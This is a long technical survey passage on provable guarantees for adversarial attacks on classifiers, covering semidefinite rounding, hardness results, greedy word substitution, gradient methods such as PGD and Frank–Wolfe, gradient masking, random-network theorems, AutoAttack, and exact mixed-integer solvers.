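If two unit vectors have inner product s, the expected product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin(s). The arcsine cancels the sine from the first step, which leaves (2c/π)⟨vⱼ, uᵢ⟩. Every term of the sum is therefore multiplied by 2c/π ≈ 0.561, so the expected value of the rounded solution is about 0.561R.

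A radius factor follows because S(tz) = t·S(z) for every positive t. If εR is at most τ, this certifies that no point within the budget exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, repeated rounding finds a vector of signs z with S(z) arbitrarily close to 0.561R or better. Scaling z to a radius of 1.783ε gives a score just above εR, and so above τ. The exact factor is π/(2c) ≈ 1.782, so 1.783 leaves room for small errors in the solver and the rounding.

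For example, |z₁ + z₂| + |z₁ − z₂| equals twice the larger of |z₁| and |z₂|. The norm is 2, but the semidefinite program gives 2√2 ≈ 2.83. With a threshold of 1, the boundary distance is 0.5, but the algorithm can prove robustness only for budgets up to 1/2.83 ≈ 0.354. With a budget of 0.4, the input is robust, but the algorithm can't prove it and instead returns an adversarial example at a distance between 0.5 and 0.713, which the guarantee permits.

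For unrestricted ReLU networks, no efficient attack can guarantee a finite radius factor unless P = NP. That result does not apply to this network because it only adds absolute values and the attack starts where all of them are zero, so moving further in the same direction always raises the score in proportion. This may not hold if the network also subtracts absolute values.

### Degree-2 polynomial classifiers

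The main result on radius factors is for classifiers whose score is a polynomial of degree 2, such as 3x₁² − x₁x₂ + 2x₂ − 1. Attacking these classifiers exactly is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a randomised polynomial-time attack has a radius factor of C√(log n) under the ℓ∞ norm, where n is the number of coordinates and C is an unspecified constant.

Let g(z) be the score at x + z, with its sign chosen so that the label changes when g becomes positive. The method needs an optimiser that returns a point ẑ within γε where g is at least as large as its maximum within ε. If g(ẑ) is positive, x + ẑ is an adversarial example within γε. If g(ẑ) is negative, g is negative everywhere within ε, so no adversarial example exists there. The optimiser has to match the full maximum because, if it reached only half the maximum of the terms that contain z, the constant term could keep g(ẑ) negative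 even when an adversarial example exists within ε.

The optimiser again solves a semidefinite program. It represents each coordinate zᵢ by a vector uᵢ of length at most ε, and the number 1 by a unit vector u₀, so that the linear terms also become inner products. If g(z) is the sum of all Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, all bᵢzᵢ and a constant c, the program maximises

Σ Aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ + Σ bᵢ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + c

An ordinary perturbation corresponds to the vectors uᵢ = zᵢu₀, so the optimum is at least as large as the largest g within the budget. If the optimum is negative, it is already a certificate. Otherwise, the algorithm draws a vector ζ of independent standard normal numbers and sets

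ẑᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + ⟨uᵢ⊥, ζ⟩

where uᵢ⊥ is the part of uᵢ perpendicular to u₀. The first term is the average of ẑᵢ, and the second is random noise with an average of zero. The average of ẑᵢẑⱼ is therefore ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩⟨uⱼ, u₀⟩ + ⟨uᵢ⊥, uⱼ⊥⟩, which is exactly ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩. Every term of g thus has the same average as in the program, and the average of g(ẑ) equals the program's optimum.

A good average doesn't guarantee that any single draw is good. A lottery ticket, for example, almost never pays as much as its average value. But a low-degree polynomial in normal random variables reaches its average with at least a constant probability, so a few repetitions make failure unlikely.

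In return, ẑ may leave the budget. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most ε, and the largest of n such values is typically of order ε√(log n). For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, no coordinate's noise exceeds 3.33 standard deviations in at least half of all draws, so ẑ stays within about 3.5ε. If pixels range from 0 to 1, this is a useful limit for a budget of 0.01, but for a budget of 0.3 it exceeds the whole range of a pixel, so the guarantee is of little use.

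Marro and Lombardi summarise this result as a polynomial-time algorithm that either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. They omit the radius factor, and without that factor the attack would be exact.

### A worked example with three coordinates

An attack on the score τ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃ from the origin, with τ > 0 and a budget of 1, has to make the sum of the three products smaller than −τ. Within the budget, the sum reaches its minimum where each variable is 1 or −1. At least two of the three signs are then equal, so the sum can't go below −1. The semidefinite program allows three unit vectors at angles of 120 degrees, whose pairwise inner products are all −½, so its sum can reach −1.5.

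If τ is 1.6, the program proves that the input is robust. If τ is 0.9, there are adversarial examples within the budget, such as (1, −1, 0). If τ is 1.2, the input is robust, but the program can't prove it, and the attack has to search beyond the budget. For instance, drawing 0.4 and 1.5 from the normal distribution gives a point of about (0.40, 1.10, −1.50). The sum of its products is about −1.81, so it is an adversarial example at a distance of 1.5. The nearest adversarial examples are at a distance just over 1.095.

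In this example, the sum is always −¾ times the random vector's squared length, which averages 2. The sum is at or below the program's optimum of −1.5 with probability 1/e, or about 37%, so the chance that ten draws all miss the optimum is about 1%.

### Why a better factor is unlikely

Stretching a perturbation by γ multiplies every product of two coordinates by γ². For polynomials with only such products, a radius factor of γ is therefore equivalent, up to constants, to a ratio of γ² on the objective. Maximising such a polynomial over plus and minus ones is called quadratic programming, and the best known polynomial-time algorithms for it achieve a ratio of order log n. A radius factor substantially better than √(log n) would therefore improve on these algorithms.

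Arora and colleagues proved in 2005 that, for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm has an approximation ratio better than about (log n)^c unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Such an algorithm runs in time 2^((log n)^k) for some constant k. The 3SAT algorithms known in 2026 are far slower, so they don't affect the result. Awasthi and colleagues also cite examples in which the semidefinite program is off by a factor of order log n, so a better ratio would need another method or a stronger program.

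A constant was possible for sums of absolute values because their variables come in two groups, the signs y and the coordinates z, and every product takes one variable from each, whereas in quadratic programming any two variables may be multiplied. √(log n) grows very slowly, from about 2.6 for 784 coordinates to 3.5 for the 150,528 coordinates of a colour image with 224 by 224 pixels.

### From an attack to a training method

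An attack with a guarantee can also help to train a robust classifier. A polynomial's value at a given point is linear in its coefficients, so the requirement that it classify a perturbed training example correctly is a linear constraint. There are infinitely many such constraints, one for each perturbation, but the ellipsoid algorithm only needs a procedure that finds a violated one, and the attack does this.

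Awasthi and colleagues use this to learn degree-2 classifiers in polynomial time. If some degree-2 classifier makes no errors under perturbations of up to ε, their method finds one with few errors under perturbations of up to ε/(C√(log n)). For linear classifiers, the attack is exact, so the method loses no robustness.

They also prove that some loss is unavoidable for degree 2. Unless NP = RP, an efficient learner that always finds a robust classifier when one exists must give up a factor of about the square root of the best ratio for quadratic programming. If it gives up nothing, it can't guarantee an error rate below ¼. These lower bounds apply to learners that must return a degree-2 polynomial.

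### Networks with one hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues extend the semidefinite program to ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Since max(t, 0) = (|t| + t)/2, we can write the attack's objective as one sum of absolute values minus another, plus a linear function. The attack would be a linear program without the first sum and would resemble the polynomial problem without the second, but an ordinary network has both.

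For the first sum, the program again introduces a variable between −1 and 1 for each absolute value. During rounding, the algorithm reduces the noise in these variables, to keep them close to their limits, and increases the noise in the perturbation by the same factor, so the products of the two keep the same averages. But noise in the perturbation also makes the subtracted absolute values larger on average, and the program evaluates them only at the average perturbation. The rounded point may therefore have a much lower objective than the value the program computes.

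For this reason, the attack has a guarantee only if the solution of the semidefinite program satisfies certain regularity conditions. Awasthi and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because one can check the conditions only after solving the program, and they ask for a property of the network instead. A negative optimum is a certificate whether or not the regularity conditions hold.

Some such condition is necessary unless P = NP. The coloured-graph network of Froese and colleagues has only one hidden layer, and its output is positive either somewhere within a known budget or nowhere, so guaranteeing any finite radius factor is NP-hard. Deeper networks can compute the same function, so the problem is NP-hard for them too. Awasthi and colleagues left provable attacks on deeper networks open, and any solution has to restrict the weights, the number of inputs, or some other property of the network.

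In their experiment, the attack was effective even without a general guarantee. They trained a network with 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons to be robust on MNIST, then compared their attack with projected gradient descent, a standard heuristic attack:

| Budget | Inputs tested | Semidefinite attack succeeded on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 on which gradient descent had succeeded | 297 |
| 0.3 | 800 on which gradient descent had failed | 244 |
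| 0.01 | 138 on which gradient descent had succeeded | 138 |
| 0.01 | 100 on which gradient descent had failed, chosen for their small margins | 45 |

At a budget of 0.3, at least 30% of the sampled inputs on which gradient descent had failed could therefore be attacked. The true share may be higher, because the semidefinite attack is also heuristic here and tried only the label with the second-highest score. The 100 inputs in the last row were the most promising, so their success rate doesn't generalize to the rest.

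To keep the rounded perturbations within 0.3, the experiment ran the program with a budget of only 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.021, about 14 times smaller. At that budget, a negative optimum certifies robustness only within 0.021. Each program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer, so the 1,100 inputs tested at 0.3 took roughly 61 hours of computation. The comparison doesn't show how gradient descent would have done with the same time.

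### Word substitution and greedy search

Attacks on text usually replace a few words with synonyms, so the budget is the number k of words that the attack may replace. A greedy attack picks the words to replace one at a time, each time choosing the word whose replacement raises the attack objective most. It has a guarantee if the objective has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity.

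Let F(S) be the largest increase in the objective from replacing some or all of the words in the set S. F is submodular if adding a word to a small set raises F at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Suppose the best k words achieve an increase of F*, and greedy search has reached a value of F so far. Adding all of the best k words would close the remaining gap F* − F, so by submodularity at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k F*, which is less than F*/e. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest increase possible with k words.

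This guarantee applies to the objective and doesn't by itself ensure that the label changes. Suppose the label changes once the objective increases by more than 1, and the best ten words increase it by 1.5. With ten words, greedy search is guaranteed to increase it by only (1 − 0.9¹⁰) · 1.5 ≈ 0.98, so the label might not change. An eleventh word raises the guaranteed increase to (1 − 0.9¹¹) · 1.5 ≈ 1.03, so the label is certain to change.

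Lei and colleagues proved in 2019 that the objective is submodular for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions. Neural networks in general don't have this property. For example, a single neuron can compute max(a + b − 1, 0), where a is 1 if the attack has replaced the first word and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for the second word. Its output is 1 if both words are replaced and 0 otherwise, which isn't submodular. If replacing a third word adds 0.01 to the objective, greedy search with a budget of two words picks that word first and ends with 0.01, or 1% of the optimum.

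Most current language models are transformers, and nothing in their architecture ensures diminishing returns. Their layers can represent interactions like the one above, in which two changes have an effect only when made together. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't apply to them without a separate proof for the specific model and inputs. Greedy search may still work well on them as a heuristic.

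### Random inputs from product distributions

The guarantees so far restrict the classifier or its objective. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) allows any classifier but restricts the distribution of inputs. It assumes a product distribution, meaning that the coordinates are independent, and measures a perturbation by the number of coordinates it changes. The attack tries to find inputs that the classifier misclassifies, so it needs access to the true labels as well as the classifier.

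Suppose the classifier errs on a share p of random inputs. For any higher share s, a polynomial-time attack can make it err on at least that share while changing, on average, at most

(2/p) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − s)))

of the n coordinates. For constant p and s, this is of order √n, a vanishing share of all coordinates. But the constants are large. If the error rate is 1% and the target is 99%, the bound for 784 coordinates is about 12,900, which is more than there are. It falls below n only when n exceeds about 212,000.

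Marro and Lombardi describe these attacks as exact, but the attacks don't meet Marro and Lombardi's own definition. They may fail on some inputs that have adversarial examples, and they don't look for the nearest one. The theorem limits only the average number of changes over random inputs.

The attack goes through the coordinates in order. At each step it draws samples to estimate the probability that the classifier will err if the remaining coordinates are random. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) describes a version that changes a coordinate if some value would raise this probability by at least λ, or if the actual value would lower it by at least λ. In both cases the attack chooses the value that gives the highest probability of error.

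Leaving a coordinate alone doesn't change the probability of error on average, and each replacement improves on this by at least λ on average. Since the probability can't exceed 1, the expected number of replacements is at most 1/λ. The coordinates left alone move the probability up and down in steps smaller than λ, and over n steps these add up to about λ√n. If λ is small enough compared with p/√n, they rarely push the probability down to 0. The probability must be 0 or 1 after the last coordinate, so it usually ends at 1, which means the classifier errs.

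The method gives no useful guarantee when p is smaller than about 1/√n, because λ must then be so small that the attack may change every coordinate. Etesami and colleagues solve this by measuring changes as ratios, so that an increase from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2. If the attack may fail with probability δ, it then changes on the order of √(n · ln(1/(pδ))) coordinates, which is optimal up to a constant factor. An idealised version with exact values for all the probabilities changes at most √(2n · ln(1/p)) coordinates on average. For 784 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 85 coordinates instead of 12,900.

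These attacks use the classifier only as a black box, which makes some simpler strategies impractical. Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 random bits, and the attack has to bring the number of ones below average. A typical string is about 50 ones away from the average, so changing about 50 well-chosen bits is enough, while changing 50 random bits shifts the count by only about 7. For less obvious targets, Etesami and colleagues prove that an attack needs exponentially many queries if it fixes all its queries in advance or tests only points within the final budget. Their own attack avoids this by sampling points far from the input, though it returns a nearby one.

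The theorem doesn't conflict with the tasks that Garg and colleagues protect with digital signatures. A signature depends on the message it signs, so those inputs don't come from a product distribution. Photographs don't either, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Etesami and colleagues extend their attack to random processes with dependent steps, but in those processes, later steps respond to the attacker's earlier changes, whereas changing part of a photograph leaves the rest as it is. They state that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

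## What do gradient-based attacks guarantee?

Most practical attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of an attack objective J, such as the loss or the margin. The gradient ∇J(x) lists how fast J rises as each coordinate of the input x increases, and computing it takes only a few times as long as running the network. A gradient attack always stays within its perturbation budget, and anyone can check its successes. If J is smooth, the attack also provably approaches a stationary point, where no small permitted move raises J to first order. But it may still miss an adversarial example, even on a network where another fast method easily finds one.

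### One gradient step or many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, moves every coordinate by the full budget in the direction that raises J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

For a linear classifier, this is the exact attack described earlier. On a network, the gradient describes J only near x, so a full step can overshoot. Suppose an attack on a single coordinate starts at z = 0 with a budget of 1, and the label changes when J(z) = 1 − 3|z − 0.4| is positive. The gradient at 0 is positive, so the attack takes a full step to z = 1, where J is −0.8 and the label is unchanged. A step of 0.2 would have changed the label, since J(0.2) = 0.4.

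Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and applies a projection Π after each one, which brings the point back into the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection resets any coordinate that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value. Textbook PGD uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reports that this works badly because the gradient near the original image is small. The attack then needs a large step size, so it soon reaches the edge of the budget, where the projection keeps it from moving further.

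Chen and colleagues compared the single step with PGD in targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images (ε = 0.3) and 250 photographs from ImageNet (ε = 0.05). PGD succeeded on every image, after an average of 6.2 steps on MNIST and 8.7 on ImageNet. Every image was therefore attackable, so the single step's success rate is also its attack recall, the share of attackable inputs on which it succeeds. This was 21.5% on MNIST and 1.2% on ImageNet.

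### Minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

With two labels and a score f, a simple method treats f as linear and steps to the point where it would reach zero. Under the ℓ2 norm this step is

δ = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

For the linear score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 from the earlier example, one step from (1, 0.5) reaches the nearest boundary point, (0.6, 0.7). On a network, the attack has to repeat the step because the gradient changes along the way. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack instead minimises ‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ), where h is positive until the label changes and zero afterwards. It tries different values of the constant c.

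*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) points out that these methods return an upper bound on the decision boundary distance. A binary search over perturbation budgets can also turn PGD into a minimum-norm attack, but if PGD misses an existing adversarial example even once, the search moves to larger budgets and the final distance may be far too large.

### Convergence to a stationary point

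Chen and colleagues prove a convergence rate for an attack based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method for optimising under constraints without projections. Their targeted attack minimises the loss f for the target label. Each step has three parts:

1. The attack updates a running average of the gradients, mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·∇f(xₜ). This is the momentum term.
2. It finds the permitted point that would be best if f were linear with gradient mₜ. For the ℓ∞ norm, this is the corner vₜ = x₀ − ε · sign(mₜ), where x₀ is the original input.
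3. It moves part of the way there, to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ(vₜ − xₜ).

The new point lies between two permitted points, so it is within the budget too. A single step with γ = 1 is the gradient-sign attack.

The theorem concerns the Frank–Wolfe gap, which is the largest decrease in the loss that the gradient promises anywhere within the budget:

g(xₜ) = max over permitted x of ⟨x − xₜ, −∇f(xₜ)⟩

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at stationary points. Suppose f is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and let D be the ℓ2 diameter of the permitted set. With a suitable γ, the smallest gap among T iterates is at most

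√(2·C·L·D²·(f(x₀) − f\*) / T), where C = (3 − β)/(1 − β)

and f\* is the lowest loss within the budget. The rate is therefore O(1/√T), and halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound applies to the best iterate, which need not be the last one.

For an MNIST image with a budget of 0.3, D is 2 × 0.3 × √784 = 16.8. If L and the possible decrease in loss were both 1, the theorem would guarantee a gap of 0.1 only after about 170,000 steps, even without momentum. In the experiments, the attack succeeded on every MNIST image after 3.3 steps on average, so the theorem doesn't explain its speed. Adding momentum with β = 0.9 raises the constant C from 3 to 21, which weakens the guarantee, although Chen and colleagues found that momentum makes the attack faster.

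A faster rate of O(1/T) holds for smooth objectives if the permitted set is strongly convex, meaning its surface is curved everywhere. But *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that this excludes the ℓ∞ norm, whose permitted set is a cube with flat faces.

Chen and colleagues also prove a rate of O(1/√T) for a version of the attack that uses only the network's scores and estimates the gradient from small random perturbations. The guarantee holds with about T²d queries for T steps and d coordinates, or 78,400 for ten steps on MNIST. In practice, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of the MNIST images with about 1,100 queries per image.

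All these theorems guarantee convergence to a stationary point, which may be an adversarial example, a local optimum with the original label, or a point on a plateau. If the loss is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, so gradient descent is guaranteed to converge to a global minimum when it attacks several linear classifiers at once. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex.

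### ReLU networks are not smooth

The gradient of max(z, 0) jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so no finite L satisfies the smoothness assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for general deep networks. They cite evidence that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, makes the loss smoother. But a trained network usually applies it as a fixed linear rescaling, so the jumps in the gradient remain.

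A single kink can stop a sign-based attack. Consider an attack from (0, 0) with a budget of 1, where the label changes when

J(z) = z₁ + z₂ − 3|z₁ − z₂ − 0.1|

is positive. At the start J is −0.3, and at (1, 0.9) it is 1.9. The function has no inferior local maxima. Its gradient is (4, −2) on one side of the line z₁ − z₂ = 0.1 and (−2, 4) on the other. With a step size of 0.1, PGD moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1), then back to (0, 0), and so on forever. A different step size doesn't help unless the attack happens to land exactly on the kink, because every sign step leaves z₁ + z₂ at 0, and J is then never positive.

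The Frank–Wolfe attack without momentum gets stuck on the same line. Its gap stays above 5.7, whereas by the theorem it would go to zero if J were smooth. Momentum helps because the average of the two gradients is (1, 1), which points along the kink towards the maximum. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the attack finds an adversarial example at the tenth step.

### A failure that more restarts barely reduce

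Random restarts are a common remedy for bad stationary points. How well they work depends on the number of coordinates that have to start in the right place. Take a single coordinate z between −1 and 1, with the objective

φ(z) = 0.5 · max(z, 0) + 3 · max(−z − 0.5, 0)

and success when φ exceeds 1. To the right of 0, φ rises slowly and reaches only 0.5 at z = 1. Between −0.5 and 0 it is flat. To the left of −0.5 it rises steeply and reaches 1.5 at z = −1. Sign ascent from the right half therefore ends at z = 1 and fails, and from the flat part it doesn't move at all. It succeeds only from starting points below −0.5, which make up a quarter of the interval. Ten random restarts succeed with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

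Now suppose there are d separate coordinates, and the attack succeeds if the sum of their φ values exceeds 1.5d − 0.5. If even one coordinate ends on the right, the sum is at most 1.5(d − 1) + 0.5 = 1.5d − 1, which is too low. So all d coordinates must start below −0.5, which happens with probability 1/4ᵈ. For d = 10, this is one restart in 1,048,576, and a million restarts would succeed with a probability of only about 61%.

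Yet the problem is easy because each coordinate contributes to the sum separately. We can compare φ(−1) = 1.5 with φ(1) = 0.5 and set every coordinate to −1. Even restarting one coordinate at a time and keeping the best value would take about 40 tries on average. The failure comes from restarting all coordinates together, not from NP-hardness.

### Flat gradients and gradient masking

On the network that encodes a 3SAT formula, PGD's gradient is exactly zero at every permitted input that is not an adversarial example. At any such input, either the formula is false or the input is the starting point, so the gate that combines these two conditions receives −1 or less. The gate's output rises only when the value it receives is between −µ and 0, where µ is the precision of the inputs, so the output stays at 0 for all nearby inputs. Each random restart amounts to guessing one of the 2ⁿ assignments.

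The problem is hard even without flat gradients. Sälzer and Lange's network with one hidden layer also encodes 3SAT, and its gradient is nonzero on much of the permitted region. For the formula with the clauses (a or b), (not a or b) and (a or not b), the adversarial examples are near the corner (1, 1), where the output reaches 1. In the quarter of the square where both inputs are below ½, the output is −|x₁ − x₂|, so ascent stops at the diagonal, where the output is 0. The output never exceeds 0 in the two adjacent quarters either. With small steps, ascent therefore succeeds only from the quarter that contains (1, 1), so a random starting point is no more likely to succeed than a random assignment.

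A trained model's gradients can also be useless to an attack even when adversarial examples exist nearby. This is called gradient masking, and the scale of the scores alone can cause it. With two labels, if the current label leads by s, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by 1/(1 + eˢ). For s = 5, this factor is about 0.007, which doesn't matter to an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient. If we multiply the last layer by 100, no label changes, so the adversarial examples stay the same. But s is now 500 and the factor is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack doesn't move. An attack on the margin itself still works because its gradient doesn't include this factor.

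Rounding has a similar effect. If a model first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, its output is constant between the rounding thresholds. An attacker can often get around this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient and including it when checking the result. If a model adds random noise to its inputs, the gradient becomes unreliable, but the attacker can average it over many draws of the noise.

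Training can also produce masking. Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, and in 2015 Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make networks more robust to single-step attacks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Madry and colleagues later showed such networks remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. One possible explanation is that the network learns to give the right answer at the end of the full step but not at points in between, as in the example with 1 − 3|z − 0.4|. Bubeck and colleagues consider the theory of this phenomenon unfinished.

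Masking lowers attack recall without reducing the number of attackable inputs, and it has misled the evaluation of several published defences.

### Random networks

Proofs show that a single gradient step usually succeeds against networks with random weights. The reason is easiest to see for a random linear score w·x, where x has d coordinates. The direction of w is independent of x, so |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√d. This is 3.6% of the input's length for 784 coordinates and 0.26% for 150,528.

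The argument carries over to a network if its gradient barely changes over this distance. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer of k neurons:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x)

The weights wⱼ are Gaussian, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function. For inputs of length √d, both the output and the gradient are of order 1, so a step of constant length is enough. If ψ is smooth, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d over that step, up to logarithmic factors.

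With ReLUs, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. But the proof shows that a step of length 1 switches any given neuron with probability at most √(2 ln d/d) + 1/d, which is about 13% for d = 784 coordinates and 1.3% for d = 150,528. The jumps come from many independent neurons and mostly cancel out, so they matter far less here than in the two-coordinate example.

The ReLU theorem requires the hidden layer to be wider than the input by a factor of order (log d)², but narrower than about exp(d^0.24). If we set the unspecified constants to 1, a success probability of 95% requires about 11 million input coordinates. Experiments suggest that the effect appears at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of network and input for each size, and the step changed every label once d and k exceeded 50. The evidence is weaker for the smallest sizes, because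 the search allowed steps longer than the input. However, the average step required stayed roughly constant as d grew, so it shrank relative to the input.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the result to any fixed number of layers. The width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, must be at least a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The proof uses an exponent of 240 per hidden layer. With the remaining constants set to 1, even a network with one hidden layer would need layers of about 10⁷⁸¹ neurons. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no definite guarantee for networks of realistic size.

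Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the depth grows like a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which makes adversarial examples unlikely.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width. Earlier proofs showed that the network is almost linear in every direction around the input, but this proof needs near-linearity only along the gradient. The gradient depends on the weights, which complicates the proof. In a network with one hidden layer, however, the activation pattern at x depends on the first-layer weights only through the products wⱼ·x. Once these products are fixed, the parts of the weights perpendicular to x are still random and independent.

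*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that for convolutional networks, the usual type for images, one gradient step changes the label with probability at least 0.95. The perturbation is again of order ‖x‖/√d if most input values are not close to zero. The theorem excludes ReLUs, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it also holds for them.

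| Random network | Activation | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer (Bubeck and colleagues) | smooth | width less than exponential in d |
| One hidden layer (Bubeck and colleagues) | ReLU | width above d·(log d)² and below about exp(d^0.24) |
| Fixed number of layers (Bartlett and colleagues) | ReLU | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest |
| One or more hidden layers (Montanari and Wu) | ReLU and many others | width grows with d, without an upper limit |
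| Convolutional, fixed number of layers (Daniely and Mehalel) | smooth | number of channels does not grow too much between layers |

These theorems are average-case results of a kind that P ≠ NP does not rule out. For any fixed input, they hold for most choices of weights, so a few networks, such as those that encode 3SAT formulas, can remain hard to attack. Even when the theorems hold, the gradient step is not an exact attack, since it may return a perturbation several times larger than the smallest one that works.

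### Trained networks

Training makes the weights depend on the data, so the proofs for random weights no longer apply. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Later researchers instead studied which networks training converges to.

For two-layer ReLU networks and the logistic loss, gradient descent with infinitely small steps has a known limit once the training loss is low enough. The weights θ grow without bound, but their direction converges to a stationary point of this problem:

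minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example xᵢ with label yᵢ = ±1

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that under certain assumptions on the data, every such stationary point is a non-robust network, even if robust networks exist. One assumption is that the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, which limits how many there can be. The result covers only perturbations of the training examples.

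*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) avoids both restrictions. Its data form clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Training on these data leads to a network that classifies new examples well, but a perturbation much shorter than √d changes its answer. A robust network exists for the same data, and changing its answer requires a perturbation of order √d. The shorter perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so an attacker who knows the distribution doesn't need the trained network's gradient.

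This can happen with a linear classifier. Let k perpendicular cluster centres μⱼ in d dimensions, each of length √d, have labels yⱼ of +1 or −1, and let the score be the sum of all yⱼ(μⱼ·x)/d. At each centre, the score equals the label. Shifting x along all k centres at once, each in the direction that moves the score away from the label, changes the score k times as much as the same shift along one centre, so a perturbation of length √(d/k) is enough to bring the score to zero. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, this length is 10, while the centres are 141 apart. A classifier that picked the nearest centre would withstand perturbations of up to about 70 at each centre.

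The result depends on the activation function. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Min and Vidal that shallow networks with a polynomial version of the ReLU converge to solutions with certified robustness on clustered data. None of these theorems covers deep networks trained on natural images, and those that prove adversarial examples exist don't show that PGD finds them.

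### Restarts, other objectives and attack ensembles

Researchers reduce misses by restarting the attack and varying it. Restarts help little if a single run rarely succeeds, and its success probability is usually unknown. Changing the objective can help when restarts don't, as the example with the rescaled scores shows. Researchers can also target each of the other labels in turn. Scionis and colleagues note that the target only guides the search, and any change of label during the search counts as a success.

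AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines several of these ideas and has become a standard test for image classifiers. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

- a version of PGD that adapts its step size and maximises the cross-entropy loss
- a targeted version of the same method, with an objective that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled
- a minimum-norm attack
- a random search that uses no gradients

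The combination is useful because the four attacks fail for different reasons. Rescaling the scores can make the first attack fail but not the second, and flat gradients affect the random search much less than they affect the other three.

Scionis and colleagues criticise AutoAttack for not showing how close its results are to the optimum, so a model that withstands it may be robust or merely difficult for its four attacks. They propose running a large pool of minimum-norm attacks and recording the smallest distance that any of them finds for each input. They then use a greedy procedure to select an ensemble that needs less computation but comes close to these distances. On 13 defended models not used in the selection, the ensemble for the ℓ2 norm matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 with 4,000 queries per input, where one query is a forward or backward pass through the network.

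But the smallest distance found by a pool of attacks is still only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and it may be far too large if all the attacks miss that example for the same reason.

How much a varied ensemble helps depends on whether the network's output reflects partial progress. In the example with ten separate coordinates, PGD needs about a million restarts. A random search that changes one coordinate at a time to −1 or 1 and keeps every improvement usually succeeds within a hundred tries. On the 3SAT network, the output stays at 0 until the whole formula is satisfied, so the random search has no improvements to keep.

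## How close do practical attacks come to the exact optimum?

On small networks, where a solver can compute the exact distance to the decision boundary, the shortest distance found by any of seven heuristic attacks is on average only 2% to 4% too large. For most larger networks nobody knows the exact distance, so researchers compare attacks with each other or with certificates.

### How a solver finds the nearest adversarial example

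An exact solver rewrites the network as a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sums and multiplications by constants are already linear, so only the ReLUs need rewriting. Suppose the argument z of a ReLU always lies between l and u in the region to be searched, where l is negative and u is positive. The following constraints then force y to equal max(z, 0), where a is a binary variable that is either 0 or 1:

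- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

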